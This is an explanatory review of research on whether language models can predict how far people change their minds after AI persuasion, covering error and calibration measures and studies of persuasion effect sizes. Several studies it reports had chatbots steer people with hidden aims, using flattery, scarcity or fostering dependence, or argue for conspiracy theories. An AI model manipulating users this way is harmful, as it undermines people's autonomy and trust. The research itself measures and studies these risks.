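# How well language models predict how far people will change their minds

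## What does it mean to predict persuadability accurately?

Suppose a person rates their agreement with the statement "AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning" at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, discusses it with a chatbot, and then rates it again at 50. A language model, the kind of AI system that such chatbots run on, receives the statement, the first rating and the transcript, and must predict the second rating. If it predicts 43, it has missed most of the change, because the person moved 10 points and the model predicted a move of 3, even though its prediction is only 7 points off on a 100-point scale.

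The move from 40 to 50 is the person's attitude change, or belief shift, which is the rating after a message or conversation minus the rating before it. The chatbot is the persuader and the person is the target. Researchers want models to predict these shifts because experiments with people are slow and expensive, and because good predictions would give some warning of how strongly a message, or another AI system, will sway the public. Whether the predictions are good depends heavily on the model's task and the measure the researchers used.

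### Rater, simulated participant, forecaster

The model in the example acts as a rater, reading a conversation it took no part in and estimating how far the person moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) set up this task with real people. In the study, 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer them. Four language models then received the belief statement, the participant's first rating and the full transcript. Each model gave two to four sentences of reasoning and predicted the second rating as a whole number from 0 to 100. The predicted shift is this number minus the real first rating. In a second run, the models also received a profile of the participant, with age, income, personality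 scores and moral values.

A model that simulates a participant has less information, because it has no transcript of how the person responded to the argument. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher gives the model some background characteristics, shows it the experimental material and asks how this type of person would respond. If the researcher instead supplies one real person's earlier survey answers or interviews, the simulation is called a digital twin. The model outputs an answer to the survey question, so the researcher has to compare two answers to measure attitude change.

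A model's prediction of whether someone will be persuaded can depend on the role it is given, even when the text stays the same. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite replies and mark any reply that changed their view. Eight models were each shown a post and a single reply, and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They answered once in the role of the poster and once as an outside observer. All eight said yes less often as observers. Both the forum's records and the models' answers show only whether a view changed, so the comparison doesn't measure how far views moved.

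A forecaster uses a description of an experiment, without information about any individual, to predict the treatment effect, which is the average outcome among people who received a message minus the average in a comparison group who did not. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested this on a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the effects that the study found, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Researchers can also produce a forecast by simulation. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer under each condition, then compared the conditions. The test is whether this predicted difference is accurate,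 rather than whether each simulated answer is.

### The measures

Let aᵢ be the actual change in case i, pᵢ the predicted change, n the number of cases, and ā and p̄ the average actual and predicted changes. A case can be one person or a whole experiment.

- Mean error = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ)
- Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − aᵢ|
- Root mean squared error = √[(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²]
- Correlation r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²]
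- Calibration slope b = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

A negative mean error means that the model predicted too little change on average, though errors in opposite directions cancel. In the next two measures errors don't cancel, and squaring gives large errors more weight. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether larger predictions go with larger actual changes, regardless of scale. The calibration slope is b in the straight line a = c + b·p, fitted to the actual changes a and the predictions p. When the constant c is zero, b is the number by which to multiply the predictions to best fit the actual changes. A slope below 1 means that the predictions were too spread out and, if c is zero, too large.

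It matters that a and p are changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves, because someone who starts at 80 will usually end near 80. A model that only repeats the first rating could therefore track second ratings quite well while predicting no persuasion.

Most of this vocabulary comes from medical statistics. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish discrimination from calibration. A model discriminates well if it gives higher risks to the patients who go on to have the disease, and it is well calibrated if its estimated risks match what happens. For example, two British models of cardiovascular risk ranked patients about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the better calibrated model.

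For outcomes on a continuous scale, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend reporting the slope and the mean error, which is the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome. They also calculate how many people a test needs, using the example of a pain score from 0 to 100. Its standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 22.3, close to the 22.4 that Shen and colleagues found for belief shifts. If the model explains 40% of the variation, estimating the mean error to within 2.5 points takes 184 people, and estimating the slope to within 0.15 takes 258. A margin of 2.5 points is not very precise if the average shift is only a few points.

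### Perfect order, wrong size

If five experiments have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the predictions are in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true effects. But each prediction is twice as large as it should be. The mean error is +3 points, and the calibration slope is 0.5 because halving the predictions would make all five exact. The inflated predictions don't matter to someone who only wants to pick the best of five messages, but someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost would expect double the effect it will have.

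A high correlation between predicted and actual effects is good evidence that a model ranks the effects correctly, but almost no evidence that it gets their size right. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments. In both, the models' effects correlated with human effects at moderate to high levels (roughly 0.5 and 0.85) but were too large.

The slope has a limitation too, because it doesn't change when every prediction is off by the same amount. If the model had predicted 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the same five experiments, the slope would be a perfect 1 even though every prediction was 10 points too high. The slope therefore needs to be reported with the mean error. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent medical papers explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure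 of calibration.

Some researchers report a ratio instead. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) divides the simulated belief shift by the human shift to get a magnitude ratio, which is 2 in the example above and is negative when the simulated people move the opposite way from the real people. Ratios are easy to understand, but they become unstable when the human shift is small. The study's human shift was −0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.332 to −0.093. A simulated shift of −1.2 would be about six times that estimate, but the ratio could be anywhere from four to thirteen across the interval.

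### Right average, wrong people

Suppose five people's ratings shift by −20, 0, 0, +10 and +30, and a model predicts shifts of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The actual and predicted shifts both average 4, so the mean error is zero. But the model predicts that nobody will move away from the message and that nobody will move more than 8 points. Ignoring direction, the actual shifts average 12 points and the predicted shifts average 4.

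Signed shift keeps the direction of each change, so a move of −20 cancels most of a move of +30, while absolute shift counts both as movement.

| Measure | Five experiments | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +3 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 10.8 |
| Root mean squared error | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope | 0.5 | 6.2 |

The correlation is nearly perfect in both columns, but the slopes show that the predictions need to be scaled down for the experiments and up for the people.

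Absolute and signed shifts differed widely among Shen and colleagues' participants. The average absolute shift was 15.7 points. The standardised effect size was 0.148, and if this is the average change divided by its standard deviation of 22.4, as is usual, the average signed shift was only about 3.3 points. Anyone comparing a model's prediction with the human shift therefore has to say which kind of shift they mean.

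A narrow spread of predictions can be appropriate, however. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the actual spread to the predicted spread. If a rater's predictions correlate 0.4 with actual shifts whose standard deviation is 22 points, a slope of 1 requires predictions with a standard deviation of about 9. A rater giving its best guess under uncertainty should therefore make predictions that vary less than the actual shifts. Simulated participants should vary as much as real people do, because they are supposed to represent a whole population, including the people who move by 30 points and the people who hold firm.

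The choice of error measure also affects which guess is best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that squared error favours forecasting the mean and absolute error favours forecasting the median. Among the five people above, predicting the median shift of 0 for everyone gives a mean absolute error of 12, compared with 12.8 for predicting the mean shift of 4. The mean does better on root mean squared error, with 16.2 compared with 16.7 for the median. The median shift in Shen and colleagues' data was near zero, so a model could do passably on absolute error by predicting that hardly anyone changes their mind. Its mean error would then look like underestimation, but that would partly be an artefact of forecasting the median rather than the mean.

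### Calibration of probabilities

In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to stated probabilities. In the standard test, as Van Calster and colleagues describe it, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the disease. A model could be calibrated about persuasion in the same sense if, for example, 90 of every 100 people it gave a 90% chance of changing their minds did so. It might still be unable to predict whether the change would be 2 points or 20.

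*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) deals with this kind of calibration and warns that researchers who keep only the answers in which a model expresses high confidence may underestimate effects. Hullman and colleagues use "statistical calibration" for a method that combines model predictions with a sample of human answers to remove the model's bias. Here, unless qualified, "calibration" means agreement in size between predicted and actual attitude change.

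### Getting people right and getting effects right

A before-and-after shift also includes movement that the message did not cause. People rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, and rating a statement a second time can prompt second thoughts. The comparison group in an experiment is there to subtract this out. For a model the same subtraction has an awkward consequence:

error in the treatment effect = (average error in the message group) − (average error in the comparison group)

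A message's effect is the difference between the group that saw it and the comparison group, so a model that predicts 10 points too high for everyone still gets the effect exactly right. But a model that predicts 2 points too high for the message group and 2 points too low for the comparison group is off by 4 points, which may be more than the whole effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used the same simulated answers to measure errors in predicting individual answers and treatment effects. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a test of 11 climate messages and exercises. The models predicted individual answers about as well as ordinary regression, with mean absolute errors 1.07 times as large, but their errors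 on treatment effects were 2.1 times as large as regression's, at around 9 points against a little over 4. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the lowest individual errors but increased the treatment-effect error in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) finds much the same division in two vaccination trials. Simulated participants could be used to rank real ones where the profiles allowed it, but they did not give the size of the treatment's effect.

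The spread of simulated answers can also be wrong on its own. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that people who read a set of comments tended to keep their first stance, while six models simulating them changed stance more often. For all six models, the variability of the changes also differed from the variability among people.

The claim that a model "underestimates persuadability", which Shen and colleagues made about models in general in an early version of their paper in March 2026, can mean that the predicted average shift is too small, that the model leaves out the people who move a lot, or that the predicted treatment effect is too small. A model can underestimate by one of these measures and overestimate by another. Suppose that the five people above were the message group, that a comparison group moved by 2 points on average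 without any message, and that the model predicted no movement in the comparison group. The true treatment effect is 4 − 2 = 2 points and the predicted one is 4 − 0 = 4. The model has then underestimated how far individuals move by a factor of three, got the message group's average shift right, and overestimated the effect of the message by a factor of two.

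## How far do people move when an AI argues with them?

In the two largest sets of experiments, people who discussed a political issue with a persuasive AI ended up about 9 to 13 points closer to its position, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who didn't. Some other experiments found an average shift of 2 points, and others found more than 20. There is therefore no single average shift that a model should predict. The results differ partly because researchers set up the conversations and measured their effects in different ways.

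### Political issues

The broadest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the paper originally gave the sample as 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would reach 15.9 points.

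In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared newer models with human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets, the people being persuaded. In the first three, each target discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models moved their targets by about 13 points. Ordinary survey workers managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said. They reached 9.7 points, which was not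 a statistically significant improvement.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Targets talked about the charity Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

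Success at getting people to donate does not imply success at changing their attitudes, or vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

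Some effects on attitudes are much smaller. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) and on politics in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or asked questions meant to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, except that the questions had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly increased the effect, although the design could detect differences of about 2 points.

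Opinions of presidential candidates also moved little. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited over 2,300 Americans to chat for about six minutes with a bot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, voters who talked to the bot favouring the other candidate moved towards that candidate by an average of about 2.3 points in one camp and almost 4 in the other. The average signed shift in the advice conversations that Shen and colleagues studied was similar, at roughly 3 points.

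### Conspiracy theories

The largest shifts come from people who had not made up their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at an average of about 55, rising by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and falling by 12.1 when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o produced similar shifts of 11.9 points up and 12.9 down.

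Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 had larger effects, raising belief by 16 to 23 points and lowering it by 17 to 25. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points, so a forecaster who knew only the instructions would have predicted the wrong direction.

The average shifts were similar, but their distributions differed. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments for it moved at least 40 points toward it. The new beliefs were not firmly held. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

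### More claims, more movement

Telling an AI about the person it is trying to persuade makes it only slightly more persuasive. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial attitude, reasons or demographic details, which increased attitude change by an average of 0.4 points. Telling models to provide facts and evidence about the issue helped more. These models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values worked less well than instructions to provide facts. Across instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

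That is a correlation, but the experiments with expert persuaders included a more direct test. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

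The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so its effect may not come from the claims alone. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, and after adjusting for it the researchers detected no remaining advantage of AI over humans. The coaching result is also consistent with the number of claims explaining that advantage. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would add only about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

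The number of claims does not fully explain how far people move. When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but the average number of relevant claims, counting both sides, hardly changed (from 12.6 to 12.0). The model did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations, but even where it did, the effect was only 64% as large as before. The instruction to give facts about the issue worked best on attitudes, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested for getting petition signatures.

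The information explanation also helps explain an apparently contradictory result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI's average advantage over people was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This doesn't measure how far either of them moved anyone. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, where an AI can't make use of its speed. The results also varied a great deal between studies, so an average near zero is compatible with a large advantage in long conversations with newer models.

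### Why the true size is a range

Costello and colleagues had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. Their design still allows a partial check, because the AI argued in both directions. If arguing has the same strength e in each direction and ratings would have drifted upwards by d anyway, then e + d = 13.6 and e − d = 12.1, which gives an effect of 12.85 points and a drift of 0.75. If the two effects differ in strength, this calculation can't separate drift from persuasion, but drift shared by both groups still can't explain the 25.7-point gap between them.

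Even with a control group, participants may give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for a policy can easily guess which way their second rating is supposed to go, while control participants who talked about something else feel no such pressure. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

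Reasonable evidence suggests that demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, where telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), average agreement rose from 50.1 to 60.7 points across the sample, and disclosing the intent to persuade made people move less. Costello and colleagues found that people who came to believe a conspiracy theory more strongly were not much more willing to post in support of it. A wish to please the researchers should have affected both answers.

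Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness does not easily explain effects that last for months. This is true of the part that lasted, but most of the effect they measured had faded by then. The part that faded could reflect some politeness as well as forgetting.

The choice of topic and participants matters at least as much. In the conspiracy experiments, the gap between those who heard arguments for a theory and those who heard arguments against it ranged from 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 39 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. People who already agree have less room to move. In the Science study, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. An experiment that recruits only opponents will tend to report a larger effect even if the AI is no more persuasive.

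The studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 200-word messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and that conversations with the same models moved them another 2.9 and 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation. Low statistical power is unlikely to be the reason, since their design could have detected a gain of 3 points. However, their treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, and the two issues they tested sharply divide Americans. A longer conversation gives an AI more opportunity to supply information, which may explain the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

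The same result can look large or small depending on the units. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an AI argued openly against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted 21% of the vote. A separate experiment on the same topic, with participants from the survey site Prolific, found effects of 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5.

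In the main sample, other participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income when the subject arose naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point out of 100. Four in ten never encountered the topic, and the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. A forecast for "an AI that argues about basic income" could therefore be off by a factor of ten if it were based on the wrong one of these two designs.

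### How much of the change lasts

About a third of the effect seems to remain after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin and colleagues' experiments, gives a figure of roughly one-third for candidate support. More of the effect remains after shorter periods. Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot present social media favourably, and its effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 over three weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgements persisted for two weeks, though a study with only 47 participants could easily have missed some fading.

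The longest follow-up is from the experiments with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the targets in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A model that predicted a 2-point shift from talking to the AI would have been far too low for the ratings people gave straight afterwards and almost exactly right for those they gave ten months later.

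The table gives average effects relative to a comparison group, except where it describes a change or a shift in ratings. A dash means there is no follow-up figure to compare with the immediate one.

| Setting | Study | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI message, UK political issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 6.1 to 6.9 points | – |
| AI conversation, UK political issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
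| AI conversation, ten UK policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 13 points | 1.9 points after about ten months |
| Human persuaders, same policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4.7 to 9.7 points | None detectable |
| AI messages and conversations, immigration and schools | Argyle and colleagues | Mostly 2.5 to 4 points | – |
| AI conversation, opposing candidate | Science News | Shift of 2.3 to almost 4 points | About a third left after a month |
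| Open AI argument, basic income | Velez and colleagues | 0.36 standard deviations (about 12 points) | – |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o without a truth instruction | Costello and colleagues | Change of 12 to 14 points, up or down | – |
| Conspiracy theories, three newer models | Costello and colleagues | Change of 16 to 25 points, up or down | – |
| AI conversation, signing a petition | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | – |
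| AI conversation, donating from a £1 bonus | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 21.3 pence | None detectable after 4.5 months |

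## Can a model that reads a conversation tell how far the person moved?

A model that reads a conversation can estimate only roughly how far the person moved. In the fullest test so far, four models read about a thousand conversations and predicted how far each person's rating had moved. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at around 0.4, but even the best model was only modestly more accurate than predicting the same shift for everyone. On average, GPT-4o predicted too little change, Gemini and Llama predicted too much, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right.

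### What the models had to predict

The conversations come from the experiment by Shen and colleagues. Each participant chose a question about careers, money, privacy, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial. With a lonely participant, for instance, a harmful aim would be to make them depend on the chatbot, and a prosocial one to encourage them to look for support offline. In half the conditions, GPT-4o had a profile of the participant.

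GPT-4o raised people's ratings by about 10 points on average when it had a harmful hidden aim (9.7 without a profile and 10.4 with one). When its aim was prosocial, the average changes were −2.8 without a profile and −0.4 with one. When it had no hidden aim and tried to give balanced advice, they were 3.5 and −0.5. The average across all six conditions was 3.3 points, which is the figure the models' predictions had to match.

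Individual shifts varied far more than these averages. Their standard deviation was about 22 points whether or not GPT-4o had a hidden aim, so most of the variation must come from the person, the question, the course of the conversation, or careless use of the slider. Everyone in the study had a conversation, so the data can't show how much ratings would have moved without one. That makes it hard to know how well even a perfect model could predict shifts from transcripts. If half of the variation were noise, the highest possible correlation between predicted and actual shifts would be about 0.71.

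The size of the shifts doesn't seem specific to GPT-4o. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants, the average absolute shift was 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the main study.

### How accurate the predictions were

Each cell gives the result without the participant's profile, then with it. The last two rows show how a rater would do if it ignored the conversation. They follow from the standard deviation of 22.4 points and the average absolute shift of 15.7 points.

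| Rater | Correlation | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Average predicted shift (actual: 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 → 0.453 | 19.98 → 20.15 | 14.33 → 14.30 | 2.0 → 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 → 0.410 | 21.26 → 20.88 | 15.87 → 15.62 | 5.5 → 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 → 0.430 | 21.92 → 21.36 | 16.55 → 15.89 | 6.1 → 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 → 0.424 | 21.29 → 20.84 | 15.64 → 15.25 | 3.2 → 2.1 |
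| True average for everyone | – | 22.4 | – | 3.3 |
| No change for everyone | – | 22.6 | 15.7 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the highest correlation and the smallest errors. Its predictions were typically off by about 20 points (a root mean squared error of 19.98), compared with 22.4 for a rater that gives everyone the true average. This reduced the squared error by about a fifth, or closer to a sixth if the comparison uses the rounded standard deviation of 22.

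The models look even worse on absolute error, partly because this measure favours predicting the median shift, which was near zero. Without profiles, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did slightly better than always predicting no change, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse.

Shen and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the content of a conversation carries meaningful information about belief change. But the models also had the participant's first rating, and a simple formula using only that rating would predict some of the shifts. People who start near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and people who give an extreme rating once often give a more moderate one the next time. The correlation of 0.46 therefore doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's accuracy came from the transcript.

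GPT-4o seems to have learned something from the conversations, because its predictions reflected the difference between harmful and prosocial aims. The actual shifts in these two groups differed by 11.6 points on average, but Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's prediction errors differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. If those errors are signed rather than absolute, its average predictions for the two groups must also have been about 11 points apart. First ratings are unlikely to explain this gap, since the participants had no say in which aim GPT-4o was given.

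So GPT-4o was poor at predicting individuals but apparently good at predicting the difference between groups. Llama was worse at predicting that difference. Its errors for harmful and prosocial aims differed by 0.41 standard deviations, or about 9 points. If Llama exaggerated the effect of harmful aims, it predicted a gap of around 20 points, nearly twice the real one.

Profiles helped little. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.384 to 0.424, but the other three models' correlations changed by less than 0.01. The clearest effect of profiles was to lower the average shift that all four models predicted. This brought Gemini and Llama closer to the actual average of 3.3 points and took GPT-4o and DeepSeek further below it.

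Shen and colleagues see this as consistent with their finding that GPT-4o was no more persuasive when it had a profile. But a profile could help a rater without helping a persuader. For example, it could show that someone rarely changes their mind without showing a chatbot how to persuade them.

### The claim that models underestimate

In the paper's table, some models underestimated the average belief shift and others overestimated it, although the abstracts of the paper's first two versions said that models "systematically underestimate the magnitude of belief shift". Without profiles, one model underestimated the shift, two overestimated it, and DeepSeek was off by 0.1 points. With profiles, two underestimated it and two overestimated it. The four models' predictions averaged 4.2 points without profiles and about 3.5 with them, compared with an actual average shift of 3.3.

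Shen and colleagues described the errors correctly in their discussion of the results, where they wrote that the direction of the bias depended on the model. But the abstract and conclusion of the same version made the general claim. A later version corrected the abstract, which now refers to models over- or under-predicting.

The claim holds for GPT-4o, although the evidence isn't overwhelming. GPT-4o's average prediction was 1.3 points too low. With about 1,000 participants and errors this variable, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.2 points. Gemini's overestimate of 2.2 points and Llama's of 2.8 are more clearly different from zero.

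Errors of this size are tiny compared with the variation between individuals, but large compared with the average shift. GPT-4o predicted about 60% of the actual average shift, and Llama predicted about 185%. Llama's estimate of how far a chatbot moves its users would therefore be about three times GPT-4o's for the same transcripts.

### Too narrow or too wide?

A model can also be wrong about how much people differ from one another. The published figures allow a check on this, because the share of squared error that a rater removes depends on three things:

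share removed = r² − (r − s)² − (m/σ)²

Here r is the correlation, s is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the actual shifts, m is the mean error and σ is the standard deviation of the actual shifts. The first term is the most that a rater with this correlation could achieve. The second is the penalty for spreading predictions too narrowly or too widely, and it is zero when s equals r. The third is the penalty for getting the average wrong.

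| Model, without profiles | Squared error removed | Most its correlation would allow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10% | 15% |

These shares use the standard deviation of 22.4. With the rounded 22, the middle column would be about three percentage points lower.

GPT-4o's predictions were almost as accurate as their correlation allowed, so their spread must have been close to ideal. Solving the equation gives two possible standard deviations, about 9 or 12 points, compared with the ideal of 10. Rescaling the predictions would barely improve their accuracy.

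Llama ranked people nearly as well as GPT-4o but lost most of that advantage to other errors in its predictions. The equation gives a standard deviation for Llama's predictions of either about 18 points or less than 2. The smaller figure would mean that Llama predicted nearly the same shift for everyone, which is hard to believe given that it read a thousand different conversations. Its predictions were probably far too spread out, and shrinking them towards their average by almost half would have made them much more accurate. The mean error of 2.8 points accounts for less than two percentage points of the loss.

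In one sense, GPT-4o did underestimate how far people move. Its predicted shifts had a spread of 9 to 12 points, so they probably averaged between 6 and 10 points, ignoring direction, while the real shifts averaged 15.7. If "magnitude" in the early abstract meant absolute movement, the abstract's claim is probably true of GPT-4o. But a narrow spread is appropriate for predictions this uncertain. If GPT-4o's predictions had varied as much as the real shifts, with the same correlation, its root mean squared error would have risen to about 23 points, which is worse than predicting the average shift for everyone.

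### Manipulation detectors

Before asking models to predict belief change directly, Shen and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception tracked it. Researchers had developed these methods for settings such as film dialogue, courtroom exchanges and conversations with AI agents that have a reason to lie. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the shift, and its correlation of 0.137 accounts for just under 2% of the variation.

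The detectors may well have worked as intended, since a persuader can use manipulation without changing anyone's mind. In the experiment, GPT-4o had the same instructions and the same menu of tactics for harmful and prosocial aims. At each turn it could choose from three randomly selected tactics, such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority, or use none of them. Only the aim differed, yet ratings rose by about 10 points with harmful aims and hardly moved, or fell slightly, with prosocial ones. A detector that counted tactics would probably give both kinds of conversation similar scores.

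Shen and colleagues suggest that people had more room to move towards harmful positions, which they might resist at first, than towards prosocial positions, which they might already hold. If so, the size of the shift depends partly on the person's starting point, which the chatbot's messages don't reveal.

Models can recognise manipulation reasonably well in this setting. Two trained people who rated a small sample of the conversations agreed moderately on how manipulative GPT-4o had been (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model given the same instructions produced ratings that correlated 0.57 with theirs. However, detecting an attempt at manipulation gives little idea of whether it worked.

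### Rating arguments

In an earlier study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, showed them an argument of about 250 words, and asked them to rate it again. Three people read each argument, and its persuasiveness score was the average change in their ratings. Anthropic also had models score the arguments in a similar way, but found that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness".

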